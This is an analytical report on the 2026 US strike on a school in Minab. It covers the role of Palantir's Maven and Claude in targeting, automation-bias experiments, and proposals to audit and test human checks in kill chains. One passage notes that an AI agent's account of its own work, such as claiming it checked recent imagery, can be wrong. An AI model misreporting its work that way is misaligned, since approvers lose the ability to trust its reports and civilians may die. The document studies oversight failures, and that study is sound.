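Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

If both statements are accurate, some people thought this check existed when it did not. That can be worse than knowing there is no check, because a reviewer who believes the software has already checked for old data may not check for it himself. The AWACS controllers over Iraq in 1994 made a similar assumption about one another.

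This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development platform displayed warnings about old data, it is unclear why staff would say that the software failed to flag it. The warnings may have appeared in MIDB and MARS without carrying over into Maven. Senior commanders may have seen and dismissed them, while more junior staff received a list that showed no warnings. Or staff may have expected the software to do more than check dates, for example by reporting that the building no longer looked military. An investigator could settle this by finding out what each person's screen displayed, which is one reason the unpublished report matters.

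Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". It is also supposed to flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan takes this as an admission that Maven had the gap investigators described. The change suggests that the check was technically possible and that nobody had asked for it, or not urgently enough, though a company can add a safety feature without having been at fault.

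Whether the function would have saved the school depends on which data it can access. If it can search the tool that held the analyst's note, or recent images and public maps, it could have found the conflict in seconds. If it reads only the target database, it would have found a consistent record of a naval base. Palantir has not published a catch rate for the function. Until it does, staff who have been told about the function risk trusting it for the same reason they trusted Maven in February.

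### The damage review after the strike

A final check, the damage assessment after a strike, could not have helped the children in Minab but might have protected people near the next target. The US military normally does this assessment in three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the US had hit the school. In the third, the DIA usually examines all the relevant images and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

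One of Cohen's sources said Pentagon leaders were doing "damage control". A year earlier, a Defense Intelligence Agency review had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used it.

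A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because it had to be separate from any agency that might have contributed to the mistake. This is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But it doesn't explain why commanders could not have received a simple warning in the meantime. Analysts could have searched the target list for other buildings with old records and new fences without deciding who was to blame for Minab.

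### Which explanation fits

Officials and reporters have offered four explanations, and each draws on different parts of the record.

| Check | State | Explanation it supports | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note from 2019 | Present but cut off | Old databases | Unnamed people, through AP and The Decoder |
| Repeated target reviews | Present but cut off from newer evidence | Human error | Unnamed officials and former officials |
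| Database warnings | Present and overridden | Haste and command choice | Unnamed sources, through CNN |
| No-strike list | Present but out of date | Staffing cuts, in part | Wes Bryant, by name |
| Civilian harm review | Absent | Staffing cuts | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Stale-data flag in Maven | Absent but expected | Reliance on AI | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |

The first explanation was human error and old databases. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. This explains the origin of the error well, because the site was probably on the list long before Maven could have suggested it. AI is therefore unlikely to have selected the school. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets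 on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

This explanation accounts less well for why nobody caught the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, describes targeting as a neglected career for which he could barely find people in 2017. But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and warned Albergotti about relying too much on machine outputs. Old databases were a known problem, and in Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A commander who knows that the records are unreliable has more reason to check them before a war.

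Haste explains that failure better, if CNN's sources are right about the warnings. It also fits the decision to strike low-priority targets whose intelligence nobody had updated. But the building stayed on the target list for seven years after the analyst's note, through several reviews, and nobody caught the mistake. Minab therefore offers limited support for Kevin Baker's argument that delay gives people a chance to notice errors. An extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new image or search outside the database.

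AI's part in this was probably indirect. Maven cut the time needed to build and review target lists from hours to minutes. This made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day, too fast for people to check the records behind them. A slower system might have forced commanders to leave the least urgent targets for later. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than his article, which lists outdated intelligence and staffing cuts alongside reliance on AI.

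Albergotti claims the opposite, that AI would probably not have made this error because it can take in far more information than people can. A program that searched Iranian business listings would have had a good chance of finding the school. But in November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reported on simulations by the evaluation company Vals in which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target in 69% to 72% of runs. This result would be less surprising if the model had only an old military record than if it also had a recent picture of the playground. Either way, an army cannot assume that a language model will notice what its analysts missed.

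The explanations are compatible, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers. But each explanation suggests a different fix. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have prevented this strike, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But it would not protect a school that no analyst had noticed. Requiring a recent image before any strike on an old fixed target would cover both cases, but it would require more staff or a slower start to the war.

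## What the last human approver can take over

The commanders who approved the first day's strikes on Iran were the last people who could have kept the school in Minab off the target list. As software replaces the people who used to pass targets along, the final approver has to catch any errors that those people would have noticed and the software misses.

### How long there is for each target

If 20 reviewers had 24 hours to check 1,000 targets and all worked without pause, they would have just under half an hour for each one. With more realistic working hours, they would have much less.

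| Working pattern | Time per target |
|---|---|
| All 20 work for 24 hours without pause | 28.8 minutes |
| Each works one 12-hour shift | 14.4 minutes |
| Each spends ten hours of that shift reviewing | 12 minutes |
| As above, with two reviewers checking each target separately | 6 minutes per reviewer |

Suppose that reading a target folder takes five minutes and consulting a second source, such as a new satellite image or a local business directory, takes another 20. These figures are invented, and real times will vary widely. With 12 minutes per target, reviewers have seven left after reading the folder, so they can consult a second source for only about a third of the list. To do so for every target, the army would need 42 reviewers or a list of only 480 targets. If software fetched the image and the directory entry in advance and cut the consultation to seven minutes, the original 20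 reviewers could consult a second source for the full list.

Some questions take too long to answer, however many reviewers there are. The 2016 US standards gave intelligence agencies 48 hours to answer even urgent vetting requests, twice as long as the reviewers have here.

Reviewers could instead spend more time on some targets than on others. If they gave 800 straightforward targets five minutes each, they could give the other 200 40 minutes each. As with optional vetting, this works only if they know which 200 need more time.

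The commander who signs the list would have under a minute and a half per target, like Central Command's one remaining civilian harm reviewer, and so would have to rely mostly on what the reviewers found.

The best-known allegation about approval times concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted an unnamed intelligence officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

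Later writers disagree about how credible the allegation is. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article from May 2026, treats Lavender as a case of operators approving decisions they had no time to assess. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". Citing The Washington Post, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

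Both the officer and the military could be telling the truth, since a rule can require an independent examination that some officers skip. A 20-second approval would also be less worrying if an analyst had just spent an hour on the same target. But if nobody else had examined it, 20 seconds would not be enough to consult a second source. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, so 20 reviewers with a day to cover the same number would not need to work so fast.

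### What no longer reaches the approver

More time helps only if the approver can see something that might expose the error. According to The Cipher Brief, a person reviewing an AI-generated target list can realistically check whether the targets look roughly as expected and catch obvious mistakes that people would not make. These checks are useful, but the reviewer can't read all the intelligence the software processed or confirm that its reasoning was sound.

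Much of the missing information is raw data. An analyst who watched a lorry for an hour might have seen someone unload vegetables from it. An approver who receives a cropped picture, a label and a confidence score cannot know that. Maven lets a commander watch the video, but few would have time at a minute and a half per target.

Disagreement can disappear in the same way. Suppose two analysts think a building is a barracks and a third thinks it is a school because of markings in the yard. If the software combines their views into "barracks, 67%", the approver can't tell whether the doubt comes from a blurred photograph or from evidence of a school. The US vetting procedure requires an agency that disagrees to give its reasons, which may be more useful to an approver than the vote.

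The approver may also not know how old the information in a record is. A database can show that an entry was edited last month even though the photograph behind it is ten years old. In the Minab case, the databases may have contained warnings about old data that did not appear on the list some staff were using.

Systems built from several AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, could make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that one model may plan the work, another carry it out and a third evaluate it, so that important information gets lost before a person sees any result. An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong, so an approver who reads that an agent "checked recent imagery" would need to see the image to know whether it did.

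Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee such agents. People can audit their work afterwards, monitor it as it happens, or steer it by setting limits beforehand. All three have weaknesses, and those of auditing and monitoring are severe in targeting. An audit comes too late for the people at the first wrong target, and the work may go too fast for anyone to monitor. Steering is more promising, because a commander has time before the war to decide how old a record may be and still be used.

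Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people. Like relay staff, the overseer must also be able to recognise an error and act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An approver who has a "reject" button but no evidence against the target is in that position.

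### How often people accept wrong advice

People often follow a machine even when the evidence against it is on the screen. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a moving target centred, watched gauges and responded as they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced most events and displayed instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

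The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid displayed a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although the correct information was in front of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so they weren't following it out of blind faith.

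Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Taking the aid away would have prevented some errors but caused more of another kind. This is a good reason to use the software, but it gives little reason to rely on the person beside it to catch its errors. The case for using the software is weaker when the errors it causes are much more serious than those it prevents.

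Two later experiments used a task closer to targeting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most judgements, they received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

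How often people switched after advice from the AI depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The rate rose from 20% among people with the least background to a peak of 25% among those with a middling background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. This pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people rely on it more, though some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Very few people were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

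Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked only at the easier aircraft, which participants could identify correctly by comparing the picture with a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
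| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did, by which time AI was much more familiar. They also knew more about AI, but in the adjusted comparison that knowledge did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so something else about them may explain the difference.

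The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. This matters if software flags a target as a possible school, because an approver who trusts the original plan can dismiss a correct warning as easily as approve a wrong target.

Both aircraft experiments probably make the approver's job look easier than it is. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an approver usually sees the recommendation first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. In Skitka's experiment, students saw the instruction first and followed about 65% of the instructions that were wrong. The tasks were too different for the order alone to explain the difference in results, but the approver's situation is more like that of Skitka's students.

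Better software can also make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these checking errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Wrong strikes can still become less common. If the software cuts wrong targets from 20 to five per 1,000 while the approver's catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the number of wrong strikes falls from ten to four. But almost all of the protection then comes from the software, because the approver catches only one of the five wrong targets. An army that still counts on the approver to catch half of them will underestimate how many get through.

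### Whether a second approver helps

An obvious remedy is to have two people approve each strike. Skitka and Mosier's group compared pairs with individuals on a flight task, using 144 students in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Every crew had the computer aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other work.

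The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, the pair would miss only about 10%. Skitka adds that a parallel study with professional pilots also found such errors in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

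One reason is that people try less hard when they share a job, which psychologists call social loafing. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

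People may also check less carefully when the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 were left unmarked. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

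The two groups spent about the same time on each picture, between 11 and 19 seconds, examined almost the same area, and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that those working after the robot were looking without paying full attention. If so, requiring an approver to spend five minutes on every target, or to open every image, would not guarantee a real check. But the sample was small, and the students working after the robot still found most of what it had missed.

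The best evidence for having a second person comes from *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Participants searched for a rare letter in noisy images that resembled breast scans. Some worked alone, some went first in a pair, and others went second and saw marks they believed their partner had made. The second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. Yet in the last part of the test, pairs together found an average of 6.1 of the nine targets, while people working alone found 3.2. The pairs also raised more false alarms.

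Cymek suggests that the second inspectors may have slackened less here than in her earlier experiments because they had no other work, whereas the earlier participants had several tasks at once. The targets were also hard to find, which left more misses for a second inspector to catch. A second approver is therefore most likely to help if that person has time and the first approver misses a lot. It also helped that inspectors could find the letter just by looking at the image. If two approvers receive the same outdated record, their errors would remain highly dependent, however carefully they checked it.

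### Skills that fade without practice

An approver who has never done the intermediate work may not recognize a mistake in it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

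Their review describes how this happens with AI agents. When agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also become less familiar with the code, which makes even simple faults harder to find and fix. By analogy, a targeting officer may come to assume that a target is valid because it passed every automatic check.

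New staff may never acquire the skill. An officer who spent two years building target folders knows which fields people tend to copy from old records. If software builds the folders, the officer's successor will have to learn this some other way. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a similar effect, in which each round of delegation leaves people a little less able to oversee the next.

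The Cipher Brief gives an example that doesn't involve AI. According to ProPublica, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts satisfied a Pentagon restriction on foreign access, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

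Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from programming and office work, so it can't show how fast a targeting officer's skills would fade. Commanders have also never been able to do every job below them. They could approve targets without being imagery experts because they had experts to ask. The greater loss may be that nobody on the staff can tell the commander whether a picture looks right.

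### Training, accountability and better displays

There is some evidence that training helps. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who were taught how people come to rely too much on automated aids, and what errors result, followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but still more than two in five, and they missed just as many unannounced events. Simply telling students that they *must* verify every instruction made no significant difference.

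The content of the training therefore matters. Drills had taught the Patriot crews to trust the system. A short introduction to AI could also backfire if it moves people from no knowledge to the middling level at which Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers most often after AI advice. Participants who did well in that survey's practice rounds were less likely to change their answers, which suggests that training should cover how to do the identification themselves as well as how the software works.

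The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the experimenters held them accountable.

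Cymek's 2018 experiment suggests that accountability works better when people expect to learn how well they personally did. That is difficult to arrange in war, because an approver may not find out for months, if ever, whether a target was wrong. Asking approvers what they checked is not a reliable substitute. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues sometimes "remembered" seeing expected information that had not been there. An approver could honestly report seeing a recent photograph that was never on the screen.

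Blame can also fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns organisations against deflecting responsibility for an automated decision by adding a person to it. If a commander sets a pace that leaves 90 seconds per target, punishing the approver for missing an old record will do little to prevent another strike on a school.

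Better displays have helped less than their designers might hope. Skitka's group added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of the crews, and it made no difference. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, reported a study in which people received AI recommendations with more or less explanation. They said they relied more on the better-explained advice, but their choices showed that they did not. Users' reports about a display are therefore weak evidence of how it affects their decisions.

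Maven's defenders also say that software frees people to exercise judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* qualifies that hope with the words "in a perfect world". In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the work just as hard as those without it, and were no better at the steering task that the aid left to them. A modern targeting system saves far more labour than that aid did, so it may still free people to exercise judgement, but an army would have to measure how they use the attention it saves.

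Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. If an old building is on a target list, a fluent summary of its record might only make the record more convincing. A dated photograph of the building's yard would give the approver a chance to notice the playground.

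## Which checks to rebuild and how to test them

An approver will see a dated photograph of the playground only if someone arranges for it to appear on the screen. Nobody had to arrange this when an analyst was fetching the pictures. Before an army removes the analyst, it should ask them what else they do.

### Auditing a role before it goes

The audit has four steps.

1. List everything the holder of the job could notice, including things that no procedure mentions.
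2. For each item, test whether the software now catches that kind of error.
3. If it does not, find out whether any remaining check uses data that could contradict the error.
4. Decide whether to drop the check, automate it or give it to somebody else.

A job description is a poor guide to what someone notices, so an auditor could sit beside a radio operator for a few weeks, write down every message the operator queries and ask what prompted each query. The army could also have the operator and the new software handle the same messages for a while, then compare which ones each questioned. The comparison would also show which errors only the software catches, and the decision should take those into account.

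For the second step, the auditor has to put an old record into the system and see whether the system flags it, because the supplier's description of the software is not enough. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old data about Minab, and it apparently did not. For the third step, the auditor traces where each remaining reviewer's information comes from, since three reviewers who all read the same database have only one source.

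An army can drop a check if the error it was meant to catch can no longer happen, or if another check already catches that error using independent data. It can automate a check if a program can read the necessary data and make the comparison. If a check needs knowledge that no database contains, or the power to stop a strike, the army has to assign it to a named person and give that person time and evidence.

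Suppose a battalion replaces its radio operator with a digital link. The operator could notice garbled digits, a missing target description, or a grid reference in the village where the supply column has stopped. Nobody dictates digits any more, so the battalion can drop the first check. It can automate the second by setting the software to reject any call for fire without a target description. The third is harder to replace because the supply column's position may not be in the gunnery software. If it isn't, the battalion loses this check unless it fits the lorries with trackers or makes a logistics officer responsible for entering every halt.

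The table applies the same steps to checks from the cases described so far.

| Check | Former holder | Case that shows its worth | Decision and replacement | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and transcription | Gunnery staff who calculated twice; radio operators who read grids back | Army tests in which the fire direction centre caused 26% of the error | Drop the manual copying; automate the second calculation | Both programs start from the same wrong grid |
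| Default or impossible values | Plotters | Kandahar, 2001 | Automate: input limits | The wrong value looks normal |
| Age of the data | Target developers, imagery analysts | Minab, 2026 | Automate the block; give the override to a named commander | Commanders override it routinely |
| Protected sites | Analysts and civilian harm staff who knew the area | Belgrade, 1999 | Automate: search separately compiled lists and public maps | The lists repeat the target database's mistake |
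| Friendly positions | Plotters, radio operators, AWACS controllers | Black Hawks, 1994 | Automate: compare with live positions and schedules | A unit does not report where it is |
| Identity from a second source | Battalion headquarters | Tornado, 2003 | Automate: share other radars' tracks and flight plans | The link fails |
| Shared understanding of an order | Anyone who passed the order on and could query it | F/A-18, 2003 | Reassign to sender and receiver: readback of intent | Crews recite the answer |
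| Authority to stop | Battalion directors, the senior officer on the AWACS | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Reassign: a named person who can halt the weapon directly | That person has no time or no evidence |
| Route for dissent into the target record | Colleagues who telephoned one another | Belgrade and Minab | Automate the flag; give the answer to a named officer | Officers close flags without reading them |

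The case for removing people is clearest for arithmetic and transcription. Software does both better, and the remaining risk is a wrong input, which the old staff would usually have missed too. Most of the other replacement checks need data that the target record does not contain, so the main effort is getting that data and keeping it current.

### How the replacements work

Input limits should first catch missing values. If a device has no value for the target's location or altitude, it should leave the field blank, and the receiving software should not calculate until somebody fills it in. The software should then compare each value with its records for that place. A fixed range of 0 to 5,000 metres would accept an altitude of zero, the commonly cited but unproven cause of the Fort Drum accident. A check against a terrain map of the grid square would flag that zero anywhere well above sea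 level.

The software should also compare the fields with each other. If an observer reports a target two kilometres to the north but sends his own coordinates, the program can return the message with the conflict marked. He must still be able to confirm the coordinates, because troops about to be overrun sometimes call fire onto their own position.

Software that blocks strikes based on stale records should measure a record's age from the date of the newest examined evidence of how the site is used, not the date a clerk last edited the entry. Each kind of target needs its own age limit, perhaps a few hours for a mobile launcher and a few months for a building. When a record passes its limit, the software takes the target off the strike list until a commander restores it individually, under his own name, with a reason and an expiry date.

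ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policy documents, summarises a similar provision for waivers of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the defence secretary would have to tell Congress the reason for it and how long it should last. An army should also track what share of blocked targets its commanders restore. If they restore nine in ten, either the limit is too strict or the commanders have stopped taking it seriously.

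An army that requires a second source has to define what counts as one. Each claim in a target folder could carry a link to the original observation behind it, such as a photograph or intercepted call. Two reports that lead back to the same photograph would then count as one source, and the software could send back any folder whose claims all rest on a single observation. The second source must also be able to contradict the first. A database that copies the target list every night would not qualify, but a business directory could, because it might list a company in a building the folder labels "barracks".

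In a readback of intent, the receiver describes what the sender wants and what will happen if the receiver obeys. After the Patriot standby order in 2003, a crew might have replied that they understood the director wanted them to prepare, but that their launchers would fire as soon as they were ready. Repeating the order word for word would not have helped, because the crews heard the words correctly. A readback of intent takes several seconds and works only if the crew suspects that the director has misunderstood the setting. A display could be faster, showing the director before the order goes out that launchers will fire once they are ready. Crews who give the same readback twenty times a day will probably start reciting it, so exercises should sometimes include an order that would defeat its own purpose.

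A dissent flag is a recorded doubt about a target. Software attaches it to the target itself and copies it to every list that includes the target. Anyone with relevant evidence can raise one, whatever their job. Every later reviewer sees it until a named officer has settled the question and told the person who raised it. The unlinked note about the Minab school had none of these features.

The software should also tie the flag to the place on the map. US staff replace the whole record when a precise aimpoint turns out to be wrong, so a flag tied only to the old record would disappear.

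Automated re-review, like the function Palantir has added to Maven, is useful for this purpose only if it uses data that the original review did not. In a strict version, a second program would receive the coordinates but not the first review's conclusions, and would look for evidence of what is there. It would search recent images, public maps and analysts' notes, but not the target database. If its answer conflicted with the target folder, it would put the target on hold and send a person the dated evidence. It should run when a target joins the list, at intervals while the target stays there, and shortly before the strike. Using a different AI model may help, but Li and Hai found that even models from different families made strongly correlated judgements, so different data probably matter more.

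### A test with 60 planted errors

In a seeded-error test, a small team plants known mistakes among ordinary targets and counts how many the chain stops. Suppose it plants 60 and the chain stops 48, a catch rate of 80%. Because 60 is a small sample, the 95% interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with the result, is wide, running from about 68% to 88%. If 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, between about two and six of those 20 would get through.

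Planting more errors would give a more precise estimate. If the team planted 240 and the chain stopped 192, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%. Even if the chain stopped all 60 errors in the smaller test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 errors consist of 12 each of garbled digits, missing values, friendly positions, protected sites and stale records. The chain could stop every error of the first three kinds, 11 protected sites and only one stale record, and still score 80%. Twelve errors are too few to measure the catch rate for stale records precisely, but catching only one shows that the rate is poor. The team should report each kind separately and give more weight to those that could kill the most people.

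The team should also record where and how each error was stopped. If reviewers noticed 54 of the 60 errors but only 48 led to a halt, better images would not fix the other six. The army would need to look at who received the reviewers' doubts about those six and what they did with them.

To find out whether removing a role did harm, an army must test the chain with and without it. If the two tests used different sets of errors, each would need about 300 errors to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. Using the same errors in both tests is more efficient, but each test needs different reviewers so that nobody has seen the errors before. Testers can then examine the errors that one chain stopped and the other missed.

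#### Making the errors realistic

Errors that are easy to spot, such as a grid reference with a missing digit, would inflate the catch rate. The team should instead base its test errors on real cases, such as an observer's own coordinates entered in the target field or an aircraft with a broken IFF on a published route home.

The test error must also appear in every record that a real error would affect. If the team relabels a school as a barracks in the target folder but leaves the target database correct, any program that compares the two will find the conflict. At Minab the database itself was wrong, so the team must also put the error in the test copy of the database and leave the correct information only where a reviewer could really find it, such as in a recent photograph.

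How often errors appear also matters, because factory inspectors found a smaller share of defects when defects were rare. If 2% of targets are wrong in practice, a test with 60 planted errors needs 3,000 targets. At 12 minutes per target, that would take 20 reviewers 30 hours each. An army could spread the work over several weeks, which would also make the test less obvious. If every planted record had the same author or creation date, reviewers might learn to spot the planted records by those details without noticing the errors in them.

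People who know they are being tested may work harder than usual, while the lack of live fire may make them work less hard, as in the Army's artillery tests. Both effects are hard to remove, so a comparison between two chains tested in the same way is more reliable than either score alone.

#### Keeping them away from weapons

A planted error is a false target, so the team must make sure nobody can fire at it. The safest option is to run the test on a complete copy of the chain that has no connection to any weapon. For air defence, the crew can work with simulated tracks while the launchers are physically disconnected. Putting the launchers on standby is not enough, since one order can make them ready.

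A test in the live system would be more realistic, but it would need several safeguards. Each planted record would carry a mark that reviewers cannot see, and software at the last step before the weapon would refuse any target that had the mark or whose mark it could not read. A mark can disappear when one program converts a record for another, so someone outside the test would also check every strike order against a separate list of the planted targets. Afterwards, the team would delete the planted records from every database and search for surviving copies, since any left behind could become another outdated entry that people trust.

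An army should not do this during a war. A fault in the lock could hold up a real strike or let a false one through, and reviewers might dismiss a real doubt as part of the test. The army can still run the separate copy, using last week's targets.

### Planned strikes and self-defence

There is usually time for all of these checks before a planned strike. Suppose a block on stale records stops 500 of 1,000 targets, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to update each record. Twenty reviewers could finish in a little over eight hours. If they do this during the build-up to a war, the block need not delay the first strike. If commanders wait until the war has begun, they will be under pressure to override the block.

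A crew defending itself may have only a minute to decide, as in the Tornado case, so it needs most of its information before the alarm sounds. After the alarm, a program can compare the track with another radar's in less than a second and show the crew any conflict, but the crew has no time to wait for an officer to answer a dissent flag.

A missing answer should also have a different effect in each case. If nobody can find recent evidence about a building, the software should hold the strike. If a battery cannot reach a second radar while a ballistic missile appears to be approaching, the crew should still be free to shoot. The person with authority to order a cease-fire should have a control that halts the weapon directly, because on the Gettysburg almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered one.

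ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would not apply to defences against attacks that leave no time for one. ARI says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little from more than about seven. It bases this partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them.

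Five seconds might be enough for a crew to see that a supposed missile is following a friendly flight route, if the screen shows the route. A five-second minimum would do almost nothing to catch errors in a planned strike, because one person could comply with it and still approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. ARI acknowledges that time is not enough without training and a display that shows why the machine recommends a target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

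### The price in delay and false stops

Rebuilding every check could make a kill chain very slow. If nine checks each wrongly and independently stopped 5% of valid targets, together they would stop 37%. At 1% each, they would stop about 9%. A check that often stops valid targets may therefore be tolerable on its own but not as one of nine.

The seeded-error test can measure false stops, because 2,940 of the 3,000 targets are valid. If the chain wrongly stopped 5% of those, it would make 147 false stops and 48 correct ones, so about three stops in four would be mistakes. At 20 minutes each, resolving all 195 would take 65 hours, or just over three hours for each of 20 reviewers. That seems worthwhile to prevent 48 wrong strikes on fixed buildings. But if the targets were mobile launchers, many of the valid ones would have moved before the reviews were finished.

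The same results can show which checks to drop. If a check catches no errors that the others miss, but wrongly holds 5% of valid targets, the army should remove it or give it different data. It should be more cautious about removing a check that catches few errors if no other check catches them. For example, a search of public maps might be the only check that catches a school listed as a target.

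### What Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 proposals require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and rank them first. Both kinds must go through realistic testing, and programmes must test later changes to make sure they have not weakened important safety features.

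Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or similar threats. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. In 2019, when an earlier version of the directive was in force, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

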